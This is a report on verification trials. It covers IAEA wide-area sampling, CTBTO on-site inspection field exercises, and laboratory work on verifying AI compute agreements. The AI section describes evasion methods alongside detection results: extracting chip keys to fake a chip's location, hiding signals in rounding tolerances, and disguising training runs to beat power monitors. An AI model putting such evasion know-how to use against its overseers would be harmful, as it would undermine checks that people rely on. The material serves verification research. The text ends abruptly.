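In 2021 the IAEA said that it analysed more than 400 environmental samples a year on average. By then it had collected around 15,000, from more than 450 locations in 84 countries. Interpreting the results has also become a bottleneck. Schoeppner, Dabbs and colleagues, who all worked in the agency's safeguards department, write in *Evaluating environmental sampling data for Safeguards* (2023) that the number of samples has grown steadily and that the quantity and variety of the data are a challenge for analysts.

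Three of the 17 top priorities in the IAEA's January 2026 plan concern sample analysis. The agency wants help with dating uranium and plutonium in environmental samples, quality control for particle analysis, and laboratory capacity, which means replacing critical instruments and qualifying more laboratories.

### Wide-area sampling and the 1999 study

Inspectors take all these samples at places they have already chosen. Wide-area environmental sampling would instead cover a region of perhaps hundreds of thousands of square kilometres.

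Several support programmes finished a joint study in 1999 of whether this could work. They assumed a hidden plant making 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, either of which is roughly enough for one bomb. They estimated how much material the plant would release and how far away a laboratory could still detect it.

The study concluded that air sampling had the best chance of detection per sample. The most promising signs of reprocessing were krypton-85, iodine-129, caesium, strontium and plutonium, and the most promising sign of enrichment was the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238. Inspectors could save money by first ruling out areas that could not support a nuclear plant, but the sampling network could be expensive even under the best conditions.

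A rough calculation shows why. If a collector can detect a plant up to 22 kilometres away, it covers about 1,500 square kilometres. A region the size of Italy (300,000 square kilometres) would then need about 200 collectors, even if the areas they covered did not overlap. With one filter a week from each, laboratories would receive more than 10,000 samples a year, about 25 times as many as the IAEA analyses now. Each collector would also miss anything the wind carried in another direction.

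The 1999 findings depended heavily on the assumed releases, the weather and the background level of each substance in the air. The study also generally assumed no known nuclear facilities in or near the region. This is a serious limitation because traces from legitimate plants can travel a long way. The Office of Technology Assessment had already reported that a laboratory at Chalk River in Canada had detected iodine from the British sites of Dounreay and Sellafield.

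The participants therefore recommended a small field trial to check their main assumptions before going further.

### Air sampling in Kazakhstan, 2000 to 2001

A Finnish team tested air filters at Kurchatov in Kazakhstan from April 2000 to April 2001. The town is near the former Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk, where plutonium levels in the ground vary enormously. Conditions there resemble those in Iraq in some respects. Two samplers stood side by side on a low roof. Each drew in about 25,000 cubic metres of air a week, and one had a device that removed the largest particles first.

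Riekkinen, Jaakkola and colleagues (2002), in *Analytical methods for wide area environmental sampling (WAES) for air filters*, found that background variation was a bigger problem than the instruments. The uranium content of the dust often varied by up to a factor of two, so a more accurate measurement would hardly have made an unusual result easier to spot. Most samples contained too little caesium-137 to detect.

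The plutonium results could depend on which part of a filter the laboratory analysed. The team cut some filters in two and measured both halves. In one case, the first half had 228 becquerels of plutonium per kilogram of dust and the second had 7.4. The likely cause was a "hot particle", a single, unusually radioactive speck.

The uranium ratio was steadier, with a measurement error of 2–10%. To raise the ratio by about 10%, uranium enriched to 90% would have to make up

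(0.1 × 0.72%) / (90% − 0.72%) ≈ 0.08%

of all the uranium on the filter, or one part in about 1,200. For reactor fuel enriched to 4%, the share would have to be about 2%. The test is therefore much better at revealing weapons material, but only if enough of it reaches the filter. The Finnish trial could not show whether it would, because the team was not trying to detect a particular plant.

The IAEA planned to do that next. In 2001, Kuhn and colleagues described a series of air-sampling trials starting that July in the United Kingdom and possibly continuing in Russia. They reported in their abstract that a first trial near reprocessing operations had taken place but had not been fully analysed, and that trials near an enrichment plant would follow. The results do not appear to have been published.

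### A new American test, 2023

The US National Nuclear Security Administration is now reassessing wide-area sampling because collectors, laboratory methods and weather models have improved since 1999. It started with computer simulations and then tested them outdoors. *Results of an In-Field Validation Exercise in Support of Wide-Area Environmental Sampling* (Jubin, Dougan and colleagues, 2024) gives the results so far.

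In June 2023 the team released particles containing non-radioactive ruthenium and iron from a stack at Idaho National Laboratory. Air collectors stood at six sites between 0.6 and 36.5 kilometres away, in the directions the wind usually blows. The largest type drew in 15,000 litres of air a minute.

In the first week of the test's releases, it rained almost every day and ruthenium ran short. In the second week, the team fed about 13 times the planned amount into the equipment, but one measurement suggested that 91% of it stuck inside. If that was typical, the actual release was about 1.2 times the planned one.

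The table gives the first results from the largest collectors, in picograms (trillionths of a gram) of ruthenium per cubic metre of air.

| Distance from the stack | Before the releases | During the second week of releases | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 km | Below the detection limit | 18.4 | 0.017 |
| 6.2 km | Below the detection limit | 0.04 and 0.36 | Not yet reported |
| 21.7 km | Not yet reported | 0.13 | Not yet reported |

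Detecting so little material 22 kilometres away is impressive, and the results broadly matched the simulations. But the most distant detection was a single sample, with no reported background measurement from the same place. At 6.2 kilometres, two samples taken within days of each other differed by a factor of eight.

One simple collector nearer the stack gathered as much ruthenium before the releases as others did during them. The team treated this as an anomaly because another instrument at the same place contradicted it, but in a real search it could have been a false alarm.

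Ruthenium is also easier to detect than uranium because ordinary air contains so little of it. The test showed that the collectors worked in bad weather and that the models were reasonable, but not that inspectors could recognise an enrichment plant, or find one without already knowing where to put the collectors.

### Why only one method reached routine use

The Board had still not approved wide-area sampling by December 2024, 27 years after the Model Additional Protocol provided for it. Jubin and colleagues expect that approval would require evidence that the method works and is worth its cost. Wide-area sampling is not on the IAEA's 2026 list of capabilities for which it seeks outside support. The method is evidently not among the agency's most pressing needs, though the agency has not necessarily given up on it.

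Cost is part of the explanation. Swipe sampling needed a new laboratory, but inspectors could take the samples on visits they were already making. Wide-area sampling would require hundreds of collectors, staff to service them and far more laboratory work before it had found anything.

The results would also be harder to use. Swipes from an enrichment plant that contain only the uranium its owner declared support a fairly clear conclusion about that plant. But if air filters across a whole country show nothing unusual, the country may have no hidden plant, or it may have one whose emissions were filtered out or blown away from the samplers. The published trials are too few to show how likely detection would be.

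The agency can also look for hidden sites in a cheaper way. It can use satellite images, trade data and other information to choose a suspicious place, then take swipes at a specific building there under the Additional Protocol. A state that kept its plant out of all those sources could still escape notice.

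## Full-scale inspection exercises in Kazakhstan, Jordan and Namibia, 2008 to 2026

An IAEA inspector can take a swipe sample with a cloth, some clean bags and access to a building, but a team searching for an underground nuclear explosion would need aircraft, seismometers, a field laboratory and possibly months of access to an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. The CTBTO can only rehearse such a search until the test-ban treaty is in force. It has organised three Integrated Field Exercises, in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026, to practise almost the whole inspection, with a team of actors playing the accused state.

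### From request to report

An inspection begins with a request from one state, which can cite signals from the International Monitoring System or data from its own satellites and sensors. The Executive Council then has 96 hours to approve or refuse the request, according to CTBTO's *Integrated Field Exercise 2014 (IFE14)*. Approval takes 30 of the Council's 51 members (Mackby 2015, *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?*). Mackby had been secretary of the treaty negotiations and watched the Jordan exercise as a technical observer.

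While the Council deliberates, staff in Vienna open a support centre. The inspectors come from a roster of trained people with other jobs, because inspections would be too rare to justify a permanent force. They have six days to reach the country.

They have to hurry because the evidence fades. The cavity left by an explosion causes small aftershocks as it collapses, but these soon die away. The radioactive gases decay too. After t days, the share of a gas that remains is

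(1/2)^(t / half-life).

Xenon-133 has a half-life of 5.24 days, so 16% is left after two weeks and 0.04% after two months. Argon-37, which forms when neutrons from the explosion strike calcium in the rock, has a half-life of 35 days. About 30% of it remains after two months, so it is much more useful in a long search.

The two sides negotiate and check the equipment at the airport or harbour. The inspectors then set up a base and start with the least intrusive techniques, such as flying over the area, looking around on foot and placing seismometers. They must send the Council a progress report within 25 days of the inspection's approval. If the Council lets them continue, they can use more intrusive techniques, such as ground-penetrating radar. The inspection can last up to 130 days. The inspected state sends its own people with the inspectors and can declare four square kilometres off limits.

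At the end, the inspectors report what they found and how well the inspected state cooperated. The member states make the final judgment, as they do with the monitoring data.

### An invented country with buried clues

In the scenario for the 2014 exercise, the accused state was called Maridia and its accuser Alluvia. The monitoring network recorded a magnitude 4 tremor in Maridia at 5:54 a.m. on 28 October and later detected xenon-133. Maridia attributed the tremor to an earthquake and the xenon to a factory that makes medical isotopes. Both explanations were plausible, the earthquake partly because the area lies near where three tectonic plates meet.

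Experts from China, France, Germany, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote the scenario, and several of them had worked on real nuclear tests. They considered 150 possible locations. Because nobody has tested a nuclear weapon in Jordan, they had to create the evidence. They set off three chemical explosions to produce seismic signals, and added radioactive gases to some samples before the laboratory analysed them. They also buried pipes and borehole casings for the geophysical instruments to find (Labak, Sussman and colleagues, 2016, *Use of Geophysical and Remote Sensing Techniques*). Inspectors could detect other clues from the air, such as freshly exposed ground.

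The exercise had 40 inspectors, the most a real inspection would use, and about 25 people played Maridia. Only the control team knew the scenario in advance. They kept the exercise within it and introduced new information or events ("injects") when necessary. A separate evaluation team observed how everyone performed. Representatives of all these groups accompanied each field team.

### Five weeks in Jordan

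The Jordan exercise ran from 3 November to 9 December 2014. According to CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014), it took four years to prepare and involved 150 tonnes of equipment and more than 200 experts. The organisation had held three smaller rehearsals, called build-up exercises, over the previous two years. According to Kimball's *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise* (2014), preparatory tests began in 2009 and took place in Austria, Finland, Hungary and Jordan. They included a check that an inspected state could not listen in on the inspection team's communications.

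Kimball reported an estimated cost of $10.3 million, including equipment and services that governments donated. Mackby reported that the CTBTO's staff had spent $10 million and that ten countries and the European Union had contributed another $10 million in money and in kind. If Mackby is right, the exercise cost about twice the usual estimate. Kimball wrote while the exercise was still running and Mackby after it had ended, which is some reason to prefer Mackby's higher total.

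The inspectors marked out 29 areas of interest, which they called polygons, and completed 137 field missions by 22 November. They soon concentrated on two polygons. In polygon 18, a short dirt road ended at a locked door in a hillside, and someone had recently laid stones there to make a staging area. Polygon 29 was an old quarry with cracked buildings, freshly ploughed ground and a pipe with wires coming out of it.

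Maridia's team made the inspection difficult. When a pipe cap came off in an inspector's hand, Maridia's senior representative demanded an explanation and hinted that the inspector might have to leave. The representative also said that permission to bring in a drilling vehicle usually took three weeks, though the vehicles arrived within days. At the quarry, Maridia declared a restricted zone on security grounds.

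The inspectors eventually drew gas from holes in the quarry floor and found xenon-133, xenon-131m and argon-37. The argon alone was weak evidence, because limestone is rich in calcium and a limestone quarry can have a high natural level. The xenon was harder to explain without a test, because it was in the soil of one quarry rather than drifting in the air. On 6 December the two sides signed a document setting out the preliminary findings, but Maridia still insisted that there had been no test.

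The exercise's designers had planted evidence so that inspectors could practise 15 techniques, whereas a real violator would try to leave none. Lassina Zerbo, then the CTBTO's Executive Secretary, therefore went much too far when he said the exercise had shown that it was "absolutely hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion from us". John Walker, who led the evaluation team, was more careful, saying that "on its own terms, the exercise has been successful" and that it had improved on the Kazakhstan exercise and the build-up exercises.

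The inspectors had trouble even with evidence designed for them to find. Experts told Mackby that some inspectors had overlooked obvious signs, that the team should have taken more samples, and that it had been slow to find radioactive iodine at the quarry. Teams underestimated driving times. A camera failed on one of the first flights, and some radiation detectors also failed. The experts thought staff should have run the equipment more often while it was in storage in Vienna. Rodents chewed through cables almost every day, causing some data loss.

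### Aftershocks in the mountains

Aftershock monitoring is the clearest case of a full exercise exposing something that smaller ones had missed. Inspectors place groups of four seismometers around the search area to pick up tiny tremors from a collapsing cavity, with each group spread over about 100 metres. According to *The Seismic Aftershock Monitoring System (SAMS) for OSI* (Gestermann, Sick and colleagues, 2016), one aim in Jordan was to record tremors down to magnitude −2. Ground motion falls tenfold with each step down the magnitude scale, so at the same distance such a tremor shakes the ground one-millionth as much as the magnitude 4 event that began the scenario.

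The team tested and improved the hardware, software and working methods in build-up exercises in Austria and Hungary before going to the Dead Sea, where the search area rose from about 420 metres below sea level to 1,850 metres above it. Gestermann, Sick and colleagues (2015) report in *The Seismic Aftershock Monitoring System (SAMS) for On-Site Inspection* that this terrain caused "considerable limitations" that they had not expected after the earlier exercises.

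They concluded that inspectors needed better guidance on installing seismometers in different kinds of ground, and precise records of each sensor's details. Without those records, analysts can put a tremor in the wrong place. Seismic waves travel at around five kilometres a second in hard rock, so an error of a tenth of a second in one station's clock corresponds to about 500 metres. An error of that size matters in the later stages of an inspection, when the places under investigation may be no bigger than a football pitch.

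Outdoor practice on gentler terrain had not revealed these problems. This is a reason to vary the terrain between exercises, even though familiar sites are cheaper and easier to arrange.

### Progress since 2008

The 2008 exercise took place at Semipalatinsk, the former Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. Inspectors used 10 of the treaty's 17 techniques, compared with 15 in Jordan in 2014. The United States did not attend in 2008 because the Bush administration did not take part in any work on inspections. The United States joined the 2014 exercise and brought experts from its weapons laboratories. Some participants found the Jordan scenario more credible than the one in Kazakhstan.

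*On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, by Summers and Bramnik of the CTBTO's inspection division, compares what inspectors did in the first two exercises with what the CTBTO expected to have ready for the third. The table lists the techniques that changed most or remained incomplete.

| Technique | Used in Kazakhstan, 2008 | Used in Jordan, 2014 | Expected to be ready for Namibia, 2026 |
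|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma radiation surveys | To a limited extent, with donated equipment below specification | Yes, with help from states | Yes |
| Radioactive xenon | No | Fully or partly, with help from states | Yes |
| Argon-37 | Demonstration only | Fully or partly, with help from states | Analysis away from the site only |
| Aftershock monitoring | 30 stations | 50 stations | Yes, with data sent by remote link |
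| Infrared and other imaging beyond visible light | No | At least partly, with help from states | Yes |
| Mapping small changes in gravity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seismic surveys with an artificial source | No | Partly, with help from states | Yes, with a hired source |
| Resonance seismometry | No | No | Partly, with no means of processing the data |
| Drilling | No | No | As a concept |

The CTBTO has clearly made progress, particularly in owning or hiring what it once had to borrow. But two of the 17 techniques have remained unfinished through all three exercises. Drilling is probably the more serious gap, since it could bring up radioactive debris from the explosion.

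In Jordan, inspectors analysed argon-37 in what was then the world's only portable laboratory for the purpose, with help from member states. Eleven years later, at the end of 2025, the CTBTO's own prototype was still being designed, according to its annual report. Until it has one, inspectors can ship samples to a laboratory elsewhere. This is tolerable because only 13% of the argon-37 would decay during a week in transit, compared with 60% of any xenon-133. But borrowing equipment for an exercise shows only that inspectors can use it, not that they would have it in a real inspection.

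The last build-up exercise before Namibia took place in Hungary in 2024. Afterwards the CTBTO bought more generators and five cargo units for loading equipment onto aircraft. It also made its flight-recording equipment easier to install, so that four inspectors can now record position-tagged observations at the same time. In late 2025, 13 experts from seven countries, six local experts and CTBTO staff tried out seismic and electrical methods near a cave in Slovakia. For the first time in this programme, they used distributed acoustic sensing, in which a fibre-optic cable replaces many separate vibration sensors. China provided much of the technical support.

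### Sri Lanka withdraws and Namibia steps in

The CTBTO's *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025* announced the location and year of the third exercise. On 2 January 2025, Sri Lankan officials were still meeting to arrange it. *Sri Lanka to Host Prominent International Nuclear-Test-Ban Exercise* (Sri Lankan Ministry of Defence, 2025) predicted that it would bring the country more than €10 million. In February, the government told the CTBTO that it could not host the exercise. The CTBTO's annual report does not give a reason.

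Namibia had offered in 2022 to host the exercise. Staff reviewed the offer, decided that the site and facilities were still suitable, and got permission in May 2025 to negotiate. Namibia confirmed in November. The change of host delayed the exercise by only a year, even though it required a new search area and new contracts. The delay would probably have been longer without Namibia's earlier offer.

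The field activities were due to run from 10 October to 20 November 2026, six weeks compared with five in Jordan. Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026) gives 5 October as the start, perhaps because preparations began then. The exercise was about the same size as the one in Jordan, both in weight of equipment and number of people. Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) puts the cost at 150 million Namibian dollars, very roughly 9 million US dollars. That looks similar to Kimball's estimate for Jordan, but donated equipment can double the total, which makes comparisons risky. The exercise also takes a lot of staff time. Summers and Bramnik expected about a third of the 250 participants to be CTBTO employees, or around a quarter of the organization's staff.

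The inspectors entered through the port of Walvis Bay and were based in Swakopmund. By 16 October they were searching about 900 square kilometres of the Erongo region for sites the organisers had prepared. The area includes desert, rock, dry riverbeds and the Rössing uranium mine. Natural uranium in the soil makes radiation surveys harder, because inspectors have to pick out unusual readings from a high background. The area is therefore a good test of whether they can avoid false alarms.

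The Namib Times reported before the exercise began that the organisers would use artificially generated data, with no explosives, radiation or nuclear material. If they kept to this, the Namibian exercise was in one respect a less demanding test than the one in Jordan, where the laboratory analysed real radioactive gas. Artificial data can show whether a team requests the right measurement and interprets it correctly, but not whether a detector in the desert would have picked up the gas.

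The two exercises also differed in how the equipment was transported. In Jordan, according to Mackby, the CTBTO packed and dispatched all 150 tonnes within the six days the scenario allowed. For Namibia, Xinhua reported, some of the equipment went by sea. A ship from Europe takes weeks to reach Walvis Bay, so the exercise could not have shown that the whole load would arrive in time for a real inspection. Some of the equipment sent by sea may have been needed only for the exercise, and the new cargo units should make the rest easier to transport.

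The CTBTO does not appear to have published a closing statement or an evaluation for the Namibia exercise by early December 2026. The full schedule and the list of available techniques show what it meant to test, but it is still unknown whether the inspectors found the prepared sites, which instruments failed and how long each step took. After the Jordan exercise, workshops for participants were planned for the following April and June, and a plan for acting on the lessons was due at the end of that year. On a similar timetable, the lessons from Namibia would be available during 2027.

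### How realistic can an exercise be?

Nalin de Silva, of Sri Lanka's Geological Survey and Mines Bureau, complains in *Bridging the gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise* (2025) that exercise organisers have plenty of time to choose locations and make arrangements, work that would have to be done in a few days in a real inspection. Organisers may also be flexible about the number of inspectors, and the injects they need to keep the story moving can change what the inspectors pay attention to. De Silva accepts that some of this is unavoidable but wants organisers to limit it so that the exercise does not differ too much from a real inspection.

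Another problem is that Maridia's representatives were playing a role. They could delay and complain, but they had no nuclear programme to protect and no reason to fear sanctions. One of them, Charles Carrigan, came from the American laboratory that had developed the inspectors' system for sampling soil gas, and so was probably a well-informed opponent. A real government might know less about the equipment but be far more determined to keep it away from the right place.

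The organisers try to make exercises realistic but do not claim that they are the same as inspections. The CTBTO reported in November 2025 that Oleg Rozhkov, who directs its inspection division, described the Namibian scenario as designed to be "as close to a real on-site inspection as possible". Summers and Bramnik explain that injects can speed up, disturb or redirect the work so that the exercise meets its aims. Without them, inspectors might spend six weeks searching the wrong area and leave half their instruments unused. The CTBTO also brought in outside evaluators and had other experts review the scenario.

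This is a reasonable answer if the aim is to find out whether people, equipment and procedures work together. In some ways the Jordan exercise was harder than a real inspection. The organisers compressed the first 25 days into 10 and allowed 30 days overall, and inspectors worked 12 to 14 hours a day. Carrigan complained of having many technologies and little time to use them. Broken cameras, bad time estimates and an offended host are also real problems, even in a scripted exercise.

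Three exercises are too few to show how often inspectors would catch a cheat. Even if all three were perfectly realistic and evaluators judged them successful, the detection rate could still be quite low. An inspectorate that found the evidence in only 37% of cases would have about a 5% chance (0.37³) of succeeding three times in a row. The Jordan exercise also revealed little about false accusations, because Maridia was guilty. A scenario with an innocent state, an earthquake and a nearby isotope factory would test for them better.

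### Twelve years without a full rehearsal

South Korea was considering hosting the next exercise when the one in Jordan ended, but the CTBTO did not hold another for 12 years. Over a gap that long, inspectors retire or change jobs, software goes out of date, and fewer people remember why a procedure exists. A real inspection would rely on people from the roster, many of whom would not have taken part in a full exercise.

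The CTBTO tries to fill the gap with training. At the end of 2025 it had 140 people on its roster and 96 more in training, from 74 countries. Between October and December it marked everyone on the roster as "pending refresher" until they had passed two timed online tests. It also ran eight sessions near Vienna where 45 experts handled the equipment. These are sensible and fairly cheap ways to keep up individual skills, but an online test cannot reproduce the problem the seismologists had in the mountains or show whether four teams can share one field laboratory.

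A research paper summarised in Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper* compares the exercises in Kazakhstan and Jordan. It argues that the CTBTO needs regular, realistic exercises to stay ready, and recommends better logistics and better ways to combine data. The conclusion is to be expected because the CTBTO's own fellowship programme supported the work, but the faults found in Jordan are also evidence for it.

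Paying for regular exercises will be difficult. The CTBTO's member states have frozen its budget for 2026 and 2027 in cash terms, at about $139 million a year. With 3% inflation, it would lose about $4 million in purchasing power each year. Many states are also paying late. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had collected about 84% of that year's dues, compared with roughly 94–95% a year earlier. If the dues matched the budget, about $22 million was missing, more than the higher estimate of the Jordan exercise's cost.

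Collection of signatories' contributions had improved slightly when the EU addressed the CTBTO's budget committee in 2026 and asked about contingency plans in case the money did not arrive. In August it urged all signatories to pay their arrears "without further delay" and called payment crucial while the budget was frozen.

Inspections may not be the first priority for available funding. In another statement that year, the EU was especially worried about the upkeep of the monitoring network. Norway (2026) told the same August meeting that states must preserve the network "above all". When governments gave up $12.4 million of an earlier cash surplus, $9.9 million went to the network and $2.3 million to training and other support for member states, leaving about $0.1 million for everything else.

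That order of priorities is defensible, because the stations monitor for explosions every day and nobody can yet request an inspection. But inspections must also be ready when the treaty enters into force, and the CTBTO cannot build an experienced team in the 180 days between the last ratification and that date. If money stays tight, it could hold more small tests like the one in Slovakia, each covering a few techniques. Those would keep the instruments working and some of the specialists in practice, but the CTBTO would still need another way to test whether a whole team could work together under a six-day deadline.

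## AI verification research and tests, 2020 to 2026

The CTBTO has rehearsed in the field most of the inspection techniques that the test-ban treaty allows. Researchers working on AI verification have no treaty to prepare for, and most of their instruments are still designs or laboratory prototypes. Amodo, an engineering firm that now builds verification equipment, dates the field to 2020 in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. That year, a month before the release of the language model GPT-3, researchers from companies, universities and think tanks called for experts in computer security, hardware and cryptography to help make claims about AI checkable. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wrote in 2026 that barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side, even on an optimistic count.

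Several methods did well in laboratory tests published in 2026. But no published trial appears to have set an independent inspector against an uncooperative operator in a working data centre.

### What inspectors might have to confirm

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, work through three claims that one government might want to check about another:

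- its AI chips are where it says they are;
- a known data centre is not carrying out a large training run;
- the model that outsiders tested is the one the developer actually uses.

Training creates or improves a model, while inference runs a finished model to answer requests. An agreement might restrict training but allow inference, so inspectors would need to tell them apart.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task much as the IAEA does. Inspectors would check that declared computing was what the operator said it was, and would look for undeclared computing in both known and hidden data centres.

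Verifying the location of chips needs the least new technology. Inspectors could count chips, install cameras and return later to recount. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits. That rating is based on the lack of technical obstacles and the precedent of nuclear inspections, not on a trial under an AI agreement.

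A chip could also help to prove its own location by answering a message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after t seconds limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ 300,000 km per second × t / 2.

If a chip replies to a server within two milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of that server. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its reply. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in another device near the server, and that device could answer for a chip on another continent.

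Neither method finds undeclared chips. The IAEA has struggled with the same problem in wide-area sampling. To avoid it, Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and a developer could spread a forbidden training run over many small sites.

### Signed reports from the chip

With hardware attestation, a chip signs a report of the software and model it has loaded. Manufacturers combine this with confidential computing, which encrypts data so that the machine's owner cannot read it. NVIDIA's recent AI chips have both features, and attestation is the only one of the main technical verification methods that companies already sell.

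*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI developer Anthropic. They showed how each side could inspect the code and then run it on private data from several organisations, without any of them revealing its data to the others. Harack thinks companies and oversight bodies could use the approach at scale today. The test had the most realistic participants so far, including a government institute and a leading developer. But they were cooperating, and Harack does not report any attempt to cheat, an error rate or a cost.

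An inspector who relies on attestation has to trust the chip's designer, the factory that made it and whoever manages the keys. That would be hard for a Chinese inspector examining an American chip. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that May, adds that current versions give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. They are also typically unsuitable for the largest models, which take up several terabytes of memory. Harack considers confidential computing good enough for commercial models but warns against relying on it to withstand a serious effort by the United States or China to break it. Attestation also provides no information about chips that lack the feature or that the operator has hidden.

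### Running the work again

Recomputation means repeating a sample of logged AI work to check that the log is accurate. The operator first gives the inspector a hash of each record, a short code that will no longer match the record if anyone alters it. Later the inspector picks some of the hashes, and the operator sends the matching records to a secure facility. The facility runs the same model on the same inputs and compares the results with those in the log.

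The comparison is difficult because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. AI chips add up huge quantities of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and software, so two runs of the same computation can give slightly different results even when nobody has cheated.

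An inspector could accept results that are nearly the same, but a cheat could exploit that tolerance by hiding messages in the small differences or running extra work alongside the declared work. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that the tolerance is usually unnecessary. Language models on rented NVIDIA chips gave identical results, down to the last bit, when five things stayed the same:

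- the type of chip;
- the software versions;
- the number format;
- the way the work was divided between chips;
- the number of requests the chip handled at once.

Only the last of these changes constantly while a model is in service, so the operator would have to log one extra whole number per run. The exceptions were a few routines for compressed models, which add numbers in whatever order they arrive, so even repeated runs on the same chip gave different results.

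Cankaya also wrote a program that predicts the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor, and tested it on a complete pass through a small language model. An inspector would therefore not need the same hardware as the operator. This is a strong laboratory result, but it covers only inference, and the test did not include attempts to cheat. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) extends recomputation to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, for customers who want to check a company's work. It allows for small differences between the results. The check runs inside protected hardware, so the customer still has to trust a chip maker.

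An operator could also leave the forbidden work out of the log. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a device on every cable leading out of a data centre to hash everything that passes through. The device would also rewrite the parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal and adjust the message's timing. The operator could monitor the line to the inspector through a passive optical splitter to check that only hashes went out.

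This is a specification rather than a working device. Its designers expect a demonstration version to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a comparatively small sum for parts. Someone would have to guard the building to make sure there was no other cable or radio link. The device would make it hard to get the results of secret computing out, but would not directly stop the computing itself.

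Amodo is working on a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Its announcement does not specify the workload, error rates or costs.

### Watching the power supply

To train a large model, many chips calculate together and then exchange their results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Power use rises during the calculation and falls during the exchange. Inference has no such steady rhythm because the mix of requests keeps changing. Training also includes a step that inference lacks, in which the chip updates the model, causing a brief, deep dip in power.

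Researchers have looked for these signs at three distances from the chip. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, based a detector on the chip's own readings of its power, memory use and activity. They recorded 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 inference workloads and 19 jobs unrelated to AI. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, report that this detector averaged 98.2% accuracy over 20 kinds of disguise but caught only 42.6% of the hardest kind. In that disguise, the operator makes small changes to a model in short bursts between long stretches of inference. The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so a cheating operator could replay readings from an innocent job.

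Gargiulo and Kulp used a sensor that the inspector would own, a current probe clamped around the power cable of a single H200 chip. It took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their detector distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

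The researchers then disguised training in four ways and made 680 more recordings. To measure detection of an unfamiliar disguise, they taught the detector three of the disguises and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the training in three of the four cases. For the short bursts of small changes, the detection rate was lower and much less certain (95% confidence interval 48–88%). Adding a rule that looked for a characteristic dip in power raised the interval to 98–100%, but the researchers designed that rule for this disguise, so a new one may still evade it. Disguising the training made it 28–69% slower, depending on the disguise and the model.

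The test used only one chip, which Amodo provided. The researchers ensured that every training recording contained at least one complete update of the model. A five-second check could miss a real training run that updated less often.

Inspectors would probably not be allowed to attach a probe to every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, therefore examined whether a meter at the building's power input would be enough. The once-a-second rhythm should still be visible there, but its frequency drifts. A five-minute recording can separate frequencies 1/300 of a hertz apart. If a chip overheats and slows the whole run by 10%, the frequency moves by about 0.1 hertz, or 30 times that spacing. A detector designed to find a sharp peak at one frequency then loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar that tracks the peak as its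 frequency changes.

In simulations, their detector caught at least 96% of training runs from five-minute recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate, when the operator was not hiding anything. Of eight ways to hide training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per round succeeded, concealing it in up to 73% of the recordings. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate. In small-scale training, hiding this way also required 93–267% more compute to get an equally good model.

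At a 1% false-alarm rate per recording, each data centre would cause about three false alarms a day. The day-long test produces far fewer, but an inspectorate that applied it daily to 100 data centres would still have to resolve about 37 a year. Other machinery with a similar rhythm also sets off the detector and might cause some of them.

All these figures come from a model of a data centre. Kimpson and colleagues took the training pattern from earlier research on power grids, but had to construct the inference pattern themselves. They gave the main job 90% of the power available for AI work. A smaller training run hidden behind a large inference business would presumably be harder to detect.

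A power meter cannot identify which model is running or what data it is being trained on. The AViD account describes this as a possible advantage in international agreements, because such a coarse measurement reveals few commercial secrets.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a computation is correct, and others can check it without seeing the secret data used. A developer could use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model. The inspector would rely mainly on mathematics rather than on a chip maker. But the proof covers only that computation and cannot rule out other work on the same machines.

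The main obstacle is speed. Producing a proof has taken many orders of magnitude longer than the inference it describes. According to the AViD account, research groups have narrowed this gap over the past two years, and real-time proofs for the most advanced models could plausibly arrive in the coming years. IFP still considers the overhead unacceptably high for such models. It cites the ZPrize competitions, which paid out more than $4 million and made the cryptography 2.3 to 11.3 times faster on average, and up to 150 times faster in one category. If a proof took 10,000 times as long as the inference, a 150-fold improvement would still leave it taking about 67 times as long.

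### From laboratory to data centre

None of these methods has clearly completed a field trial, the fourth of the six stages between a stated need and routine use. The stage given for each method in the table is a judgement based on the published tests.

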